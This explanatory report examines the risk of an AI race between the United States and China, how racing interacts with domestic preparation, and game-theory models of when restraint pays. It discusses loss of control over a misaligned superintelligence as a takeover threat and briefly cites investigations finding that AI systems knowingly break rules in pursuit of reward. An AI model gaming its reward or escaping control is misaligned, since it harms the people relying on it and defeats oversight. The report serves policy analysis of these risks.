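# Avoiding an AI Race Between States and Preparing Societies at Home

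## What an AI race is and why it matters for policy at home

An AI race is a competition in which each side develops artificial intelligence faster because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that would each build AI just as fast if the other did not exist are not racing. Companies race too, but in political debate the phrase usually refers to the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

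An AI race between states affects policy at home, as well as diplomacy and defence, because a government has only one legislature, one budget and a limited number of officials who understand the technology. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has reason to spare them delays, testing requirements and taxes. It may also expect AI to put people out of work or help someone build a weapon, which gives it reason to impose some of those requirements and raise taxes. How much these aims conflict is an open question, and in some areas they may not conflict at all.

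### Three contests under one name

The oldest kind of race between states is the arms race, in which rivals build up military power in response to each other. Britain and Germany did this with battleships from 1897 to 1914. In the AI version, states compete over autonomous weapons, cyberattack tools and systems that advise commanders, and the loser ends up weaker on the battlefield.

Commercial and technological rivalry is a contest over who sells the chips, models and services and who has to buy them. Dafoe (2018), in the research agenda *AI Governance*, suggested that AI might favour large firms so strongly that a few would capture most of the value worldwide. He thought governments might respond with "AI nationalism", spending heavily to keep AI capabilities in the country and to support national champions. A country that loses this contest loses income and some independence, but it can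 still run a good economy on other countries' software.

Another AI race is the contest to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The step usually expected before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. Once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster, a loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. If that happens, a small lead could become enormous within months, and whoever finishes second might gain nothing.

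Dafoe's definition of a technology race explains why the race to superintelligence is far more dangerous than the race to sell chatbots. He wrote that such a race exists where there are large gains from being ahead of others, as opposed to being good in absolute terms. The larger those gains, the more an actor will sacrifice for them, and his examples of what it might sacrifice include safety, accountability and democracy.

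Political language blurs the three contests, though they call for different policies. President Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), fits any of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes that people who regard AI as a "standard" technological race see no need for the kind of international coordination that nuclear weapons receive. Someone who expects superintelligence has a much stronger reason either to want that coordination or to race. And since one data centre can train a shopping assistant, a military planning tool and a system that is a step towards superintelligence, an outsider cannot easily tell which contest a rival has entered.

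### The security dilemma

This leads to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

Suppose country A trains a system that finds flaws in software, because it wants to repair its own power grid before criminals break in. The same system could find flaws in country B's grid, and B cannot check A's intentions, so B builds a similar one. A knows its own purpose was defensive, so it takes B's programme as a sign of hostility and orders a bigger system. Both countries have spent money and feel less safe, though neither wanted to attack.

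The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive tools from offensive ones and when attackers have the advantage over defenders. AI clearly meets the first condition. It is also harder to measure than missiles and aircraft, which inspectors can count. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear new biological weapons, or sensors good enough to find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence rests. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such threats, even from a superintelligence.

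The dilemma can apply even when a rival is not racing. Whether China is currently racing towards superintelligence is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, but they think it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that a race is under way.

### Three dangers in racing

Their article, published in October 2026, describes three dangers for a country that tries to reach superintelligence first: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built.

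Rendall and colleagues treat the risk of being overtaken as a reason not to race, rather than a reason to go faster. At most one party can win, nothing guarantees that it will be the United States, and a country that provokes a race may create a competitor it would not otherwise have had. This argument works only if the competitor would otherwise have stayed out or gone more slowly, which advocates of racing deny.

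An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state that is falling behind might let a machine make its launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI power is so hard to assess, both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead might prefer to fight while it still can. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility, because officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a source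 of tension because of its status.

Loss of control is the danger of an AI race that has no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers cannot yet be sure that an AI system pursues the goals they meant to give it, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do great harm without malice, for instance by using up resources that people need. Racing makes this danger worse because AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety. A race shortens the time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for rivals to work on the problem together. It also leaves the decision to launch a risky system to the least cautious party. If five states could each launch one and four refuse, the fifth can still expose everyone to the risk.

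Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 opinion survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. More concretely, they point to investigations from August 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such behaviour falls well short of a takeover, but it is the kind of failure the theory predicts. Their case for caution requires only that the probability of a takeover be too large to ignore given the stakes.

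### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most forceful argument for the opposite policy in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that superintelligence is dangerous, but argues that losing the race would be worse and that winning it by a good margin is also the safest course.

Aschenbrenner takes the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks lost for Iraq. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty or thirty at the normal pace.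 Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear deterrence, since the leader could locate submarines and mobile launchers and build missile defences in vast numbers. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

He did not expect China to stay behind by default. In the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has, and he thought American AI companies had such poor security that China could steal their main algorithmic advances. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make itself permanent, because an obedient robot army would remove the risk of coups and uprisings.

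The safety half of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on what he calls a "healthy lead". A country two years ahead can stop for six months at the critical moment and put its computing power into alignment research, but a country two months ahead cannot. He doesn't expect a treaty to help if it is agreed while the race is close. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheats would win, and each side will expect the other to cheat. He therefore argues that the United States should first make its victory certain and only then offer non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

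Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China will not strike while the United States pulls away, and that the United States could then get China to accept its terms without unacceptable losses. They add that the plan ignores the possibility that an American monopoly might empower a dictator inside the United States. The plan also assumes that the leader will use its lead to improve safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration makes safety a priority.

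The Gulf War comparison is also limited because it shows the effect of a technological gap only after the better weapons are in the field. A country with an AI lead would first have to procure and build the weapons and train people to use them, and sceptics of rapid change expect this to take up much of the time gained. Aschenbrenner mentions such obstacles but thinks a billion automated scientists would overcome them. The objection about how the lead would be used is harder to answer because it has nothing to do with China. A two-year lead would make people safer only if someone at home had the authority, staff and will to use it.

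### Preparing at home

Domestic preparation is what a government does at home to ready its society for AI. Interest in how it relates to an AI race between states goes back to two early works. Dafoe's agenda treated job displacement, public opinion and race dynamics as parts of one subject. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming, without trying to prove that it was. Their answer included both rapid progress and an absence of turbulence, which are hard to achieve together.

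Preparation has four parts. Support for workers and incomes, the part most voters would notice, consists of unemployment insurance, retraining, and some way of sharing the gains if wages fall behind. Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs and to shift income from labour to capital, which fewer people own. He also warned that if companies can move abroad to escape the taxes that pay for retraining, countries may undercut one another's taxes until little support remains.

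Growth may eventually make generous support affordable, but the sums are large. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that world output would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level before five per cent of it could pay for a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. Workers who lose their jobs early in such a boom would need help long before output reached that level.

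Another part is having capable institutions, which means legislatures, courts and agencies that understand the technology well enough to act in time. According to Bostrom and colleagues, rapid change can lead these institutions to rush through bad rules or to write good ones that are out of date by the time they apply.

Protection against misuse covers defences against people who use AI to harm others, for example through malware, political manipulation or help with biological weapons. Safety rules apply to the developers themselves, and may require a company to test a system, report the results and withhold the system if it fails. These rules conflict most clearly with racing. Bostrom and colleagues expected racing developers to invest less in safety research, resist delays for testing, and avoid control methods that use up computing power or weaken performance.

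### Four ways the two could be linked

A race would not necessarily harm all four parts. There are at least four plausible links between rivalry and preparation. Each is a hypothesis, and several could hold at once. For example, fear of China might lead Congress to fund better network defence and reject a testing requirement in the same session.

The most pessimistic account is crowding out, in which the effort to win displaces preparation by taking its money, officials' attention, or the legal room for new rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues for the last of these, mainly from American evidence, and adds that the race narrative reduces international initiatives to statements of principle with no force. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by urging the country to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style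 regulations". The quotation shows that politicians use the argument, but not that the argument changes results, since a senator who dislikes regulation might have opposed it anyway. Establishing crowding out would require examples of rules or programmes that would have gone through without the race.

Rivalry might also pay for preparation. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that little had happened. Within months, as Dafoe recounts, the shock had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the research agency now called DARPA. Fear of a rival can free up money that domestic arguments could not. But that money might not reach every kind of preparation, because spending on technical staff and cyber defence is easier to present as a way of competing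 with China than income support for redundant office workers is.

A third hypothesis concerns speed. Slower development would give legislators and safety researchers more time, which is part of the appeal of the calls for a slowdown that President Trump played down in September 2026, but extra time helps only if it is used to prepare. If no agency hires anyone or tests a benefit scheme during a year's delay, society is no better prepared and loses a year of whatever good the technology would have done. Bostrom and colleagues took that loss seriously, since a delay might mean that medical advances from AI come too late for some people now alive.

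Finally, rules at home might make promises abroad believable. This reasoning draws on *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator needs a deal that will be accepted both by the foreign government and by legislators, industries and voters at home. According to the paper's abstract, ratification at home can be informal as well as by vote. One of the paper's cases is the Treaty of Versailles, which failed at home when the Senate rejected it after President Woodrow Wilson had signed it. Domestic politics can also help a deal succeed. The paper opens with the Bonn summit of 1978, where governments agreed to policies that they would not have adopted alone, and the bargain held because powerful groups inside each country already wanted those policies.

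Applied to AI, the model implies that Beijing has little reason to believe an American promise to restrain development if Congress would never back it, and Washington has the same reason to doubt a Chinese promise without domestic support. A law that already obliges developers to test their systems and admit inspectors is evidence of that support. It also creates records and trained inspectors, which could help each side check the other's compliance easily and quickly, one of the conditions Dafoe thought would favour cooperation. But a later legislature can repeal the law, and a government that restrains its own companies before talks begin has fewer concessions left to offer. The link is also narrower than the other three. A generous unemployment scheme gives a foreign government no evidence of American restraint, so any gain in credibility has to come from safety rules and the agencies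 that enforce them.

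## Game-theory models: when racing pays and when restraint does

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Each player chooses among a few actions, and each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player. A best reply is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Two actions form an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. An equilibrium can be bad for both players, and some games have more than one.

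Much of the debate about AI races concerns which of two games the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust game, sometimes called a coordination game or a trust dilemma, each side's best reply is to do what the other does. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

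A common argument for racing to build AI is that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice even if the other side won't build AI, whereas in a trust game the argument is a reason to race only if the other side really will.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

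Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. Each state that races also has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and gives both states a payoff of −C. C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 if one state races and 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 if both do.

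| Payoff to one state | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C = 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

If the rival pauses, racing has the higher payoff when 0.765 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 0.265 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.77. If the rival races, racing has the higher payoff when 0.36125 − 0.2775C is more than 0.085 − 0.15C, which is true when C is below 0.27625 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2.17.

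If C is below 1.77, racing is a state's best reply whatever its rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is above 2.17, a state should pause even while its rival races, because the extra risk from racing outweighs the better chance of winning. Between the two values they are in a trust game, where a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause. The minimum likelihood falls quickly as C rises, from 90% at C = 1.8 to 38% at C = 2 and 15% at C = 2.1.

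Now suppose the loser gets 0.3, perhaps because the winner shares the technology. If both states pause, each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If only one races, it expects 0.85 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) − 0.15C = 0.7905 − 0.15C, so racing against a pausing rival is better only if C is below 0.1405 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.94. If the rival races, pausing gives 0.85 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) − 0.15C = 0.3145 − 0.15C and racing gives 0.7225 × 0.65 − 0.2775C = 0.4696 − 0.2775C. Racing is then better if C is below 0.1551 ÷ 0.1275, or about 1.22.

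Both thresholds have fallen by more than 40%. If the harm from a catastrophe is 1.5, letting the loser keep 0.3 instead of nothing changes the best choice from racing to pausing in every case. How a state expects to fare if it loses can therefore matter as much as how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

### Rival teams and what they know

The states in that example either race or pause, but developers can also race with more or less care. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather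 than risk-taking. "Enmity", e, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But lowering safety also adds risk in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

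The risk of disaster generally rises as teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one that doesn't know where its rivals are has to weigh the average case. But when enmity and μ are both low, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

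This is a weaker argument against inspections than it seems. The teams learn how strong their rivals are, but they choose their safety levels only once and cannot react to each other. An inspector who reports only whether a rival has kept a promise provides different information, which is useful only to players who can respond.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster at full enmity is exactly as bad as losing the race. Later authors allow it to be worse, which makes a trust game possible. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives a one-line condition for such a game. Two countries each choose a baseline path or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B from adopting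 what the winner built. A country on the baseline path beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c.

Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a trust game if it is less. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the threshold for c is 0.4. Raising B to 0.3 lowers the threshold to 0.28, so here too, making defeat less bad favors restraint.

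Abraham and colleagues find no case in which a country should hold back while its rival accelerates, however large c is. They assume that one accelerating country already imposes all of c on both, so the second adds nothing by joining in. In the worked example, the second racer adds its own 15%, so pausing alone eventually becomes the better choice. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Two separate projects can each make a fatal mistake, but if the first superintelligence decides the outcome, only the winner's mistakes matter.

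Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some return on their investment in the meantime. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if joint baseline development yields more in the interim than breaking away. A country that expects AGI next year has much less to lose from a rival's later retaliation than one that expects it in twenty years. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes the race harder to stop, even if the belief is wrong.

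In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence has to be a trust game. They start from two assumptions used to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. They argue that the more decisive the advantage, the greater the dangers of a pre-emptive attack, loss of control and a takeover at home. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and will race only if it expects the other side to.

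One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how much depends on that expectation. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should build. Adding the risks of war and of a takeover at home could raise the 10% above 20%, but Katzke and Futerman do not estimate either risk. Verification would help by lowering the 20%.

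*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different payoff. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since safety work slows capability down, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. The formula omits catastrophe because the paper treats strategic defeat as immediate and misalignment as distant, and this omission makes a prisoner's dilemma the only possible result. Katzke and Futerman come close to the reverse assumption, that a state cares only about survival and so gains nothing from winning except safety from its rival. Governments presumably care about both survival and relative power, but the mathematics can't determine how much weight they give to each. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND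 publication, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create the conditions for cooperation.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on that balance comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which either race or observe a moratorium, and use four variables:

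- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves the odds.

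Different parameter values lead to four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would do too much harm. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

Under their formulas, the Trust world can cover a wide range of C. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, where a lone racer wins about 82% of the time, it runs from about 1.6 to 8.9. With W = 0.7, a less severe defeat, it runs from 0.8 to 5.9. The Trust range is much wider than in the worked example because Roussel and colleagues attach the 15% risk only to the winner, so a state that joins a race adds little to the existing danger. If σ doubles to 0.2, Trust starts at about 0.8 and gives way to Safe Harmony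 at about 2.2, since sprinting is less attractive when neither side is sure that it would work.

The results change when one state has a lead, which bears on Aschenbrenner's view that a "healthy lead" would allow the United States to stop and work on safety. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states do the same thing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It should then pause against a racing laggard once C exceeds about 1.4, which supports his view that a leader has room to be cautious. But the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, taking the 15% risk and winning about 38% of the time. Pausing therefore gives up much of the lead unless the laggard also has some reason to stop.

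The evidence for the 15% figure is thin. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, and between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. An earlier group put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They call 15% an "evidence-based estimate" but acknowledge that the surveys involve significant uncertainty. These surveys cover the danger of advanced AI as a whole, but the calculation should use the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, and it sets the danger after a pause at zero. The same 15% also determines how much speed a racer gains, so changing the assumed risk also changes the odds of winning.

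Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but that it is growing because experts, the public and governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their thresholds support the claim that a state should want a moratorium if it considers catastrophe bad enough. Open letters and opinion polls are only indirect evidence of whether any government does.

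### How the speed of preparation changes the race

None of these models includes what a society does to prepare. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, add this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). They ask when two self-interested firms will slow down without government intervention.

Each firm sets its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the threshold could represent the state of alignment research or "institutional preparedness". There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster threatens, called the hazard, may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.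 Pacing at the threshold means staying level with it by advancing at speed g.

A firm's profits rise at rate α (alpha) when its own capability advances at full speed, and fall at rate β (beta) when its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant λ (lambda). An income that grows steadily for ever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. This gives

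- joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, so when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. Cancelling r and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. With α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, joint pacing beats joint racing if the hazard is at least 0.05, or roughly 5% a year. When g is 0.8, the minimum hazard falls to 0.02. Faster preparation reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, because they wait less time to reach the threshold. If r is 0.15 and the hazard is 0.05, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the value of joint pacing from 10 to about 14.3 times the firms' starting yearly profits, while the value of joint racing stays at 10 times.

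That comparison shows which joint outcome the firms prefer, but a firm that prefers joint pacing may still race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out when each pattern is an equilibrium, and find three regions of risk. At low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. At intermediate hazard, both are equilibria. At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. For a constant hazard, the lower cutoff equals the bar just derived, (1 − g)(α − β), and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α.

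The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a leader that slows down alone while its rival races regardless. The leader gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress still hurts it, so it will slow down only if the danger it avoids is even larger. A follower can't avoid that danger by slowing down, because the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold.

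The table uses illustrative values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with a constant hazard.

| Speed of preparation (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Pacing |

If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the threshold, fast enough preparation can remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far capabilities exceed the threshold, faster preparation still favours restraint, but joint racing can remain an equilibrium even when preparation moves almost as fast as the technology. Both cutoffs then stay above zero however fast preparation goes, because racers who outrun the threshold slowly also build up risk slowly.

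Where both equilibria exist, a leader can risk fairly little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader just ahead of its rival gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once. If it slows down until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less. If the rival slows down too, their formula gives the leader about 0.370. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is better than about one in six.

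The starting point also matters. Even under the pacing strategy, firms race if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to danger in the meantime. If a country neglects preparation for years, restraint may no longer be worthwhile for anyone, even at a hazard level that would have justified it earlier.

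### Hidden capabilities

So far the firms can see each other's progress. In practice, a developer may keep its best model inside the company for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival knows nothing about the new model, which creates neither profit nor risk. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can therefore race unseen until the lag ends, and it keeps the lead it has built even if the rival then starts racing too.

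At low hazard, no understanding to pace can last, while at high hazard pacing can last whatever the lag. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is within a limit. With the values used above (α = 0.3, β = 0.2, r = 0.15) and g = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of about one year at a constant hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at 0.10. Faster preparation also extends the limit. At a hazard of 0.06, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 extends it from one year to almost three. But with any lag, however short, joint racing is also an equilibrium, even at a high hazard. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

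An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), complicates the case for transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Fast enough detection prevents this, but smaller improvements can make matters worse because they let each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so both may keep racing.

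### Where the assumptions matter

Most of these models have two players, though more countries could join the race. They also treat each player as a single decision-maker, whereas a government is a collection of parties, agencies and companies with different aims. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party must also win elections, which favours short-term choices. Fudenberg and Koh find that less patient players are more inclined to race when hazard rises with distance. In that case, a government looking no further than the next election would be more inclined to race than the model's players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, which leaves out cases where a government wants restraint but cannot get it from its own industry.

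Another assumption is that everyone agrees on the payoffs. Suppose that in the worked example, with the loser getting nothing, one state puts the harm from catastrophe at 2.5 and its rival puts it at 1.5. The more worried state pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races regardless, which leaves the worried state with a 10% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Mistaken beliefs about a rival can do as much damage. Two states that both put the harm at 2 would hold back if each knew the other's figure, but if each thinks the other's figure is 1.5, both race.

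Fudenberg and Koh study a related doubt in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. In the case they examine, each firm would rather stop immediately if the other does too. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. With a lot of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." That answer fits a trust game, but a firm that intended to race could say the same.

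The most important assumption for domestic policy is that preparation advances at a fixed speed. Fudenberg and Koh take this speed, g, as given, so firms cannot change it and nobody has to fund it. If racing crowds out preparation, g falls as the race intensifies. A drop from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the threshold for joint pacing from 0.05 to 0.07 when α − β is 0.1, so a race could sustain itself by weakening the preparation that would have made it worth stopping. If fear of a rival instead leads to funding for preparation, as it did for research after Sputnik, g rises and the threshold falls. The model does not show which of these happens.

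Not all preparation counts towards g. The threshold matters because it lowers the chance of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. Alignment research, safety rules and defences against biological weapons plausibly do that, but unemployment insurance does not. It could still affect the race if it helps a country adopt AI that others have built. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, easier adoption raises B, what the loser gets. But it would also help the winner, and the incentive to race shrinks only if B rises by more than A.

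Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A state would count its citizens' deaths as a loss, which makes restraint easier to sustain than it is for a firm that counts only its profits. But a state can also lose its independence, and it can threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres, which changes the value of a secret lead. The largest difference may be that a firm in the model that falls behind stays in business and can retaliate by racing. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could be decisive, a state that discovers it has been cheated may have no time to retaliate. The threat of a future race would then not deter cheating, and a promise of restraint would depend on detecting violations before they produced a decisive lead.

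## Strategy documents and spending: are governments racing?

In most of the game-theory models, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Governments base much of that expectation on the rival's published plans, its leaders' speeches and its spending, none of which directly reveals a motive. Officials write plans for an audience, and they can easily announce that they intend to lead the world. Spending is harder to fake, but a budget shows only how fast a country is building, not whether it is building because it fears a rival.

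### American statements

The plainest call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, with public money and under military command. By contrast, private companies and investors pay for most American AI development, and the companies compete with each other. The Defense Department asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

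President Biden's officials came closer to the commission's view in private than in public. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with these officials came back to China. According to Transformer, the belief spread among them after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance.

The Trump administration talks about racing more openly, but often means a race for markets. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's measures include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres and buying more AI for the government. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea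 of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Officials who hold these views have no particular reason to hurry towards superintelligence. The administration has also let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

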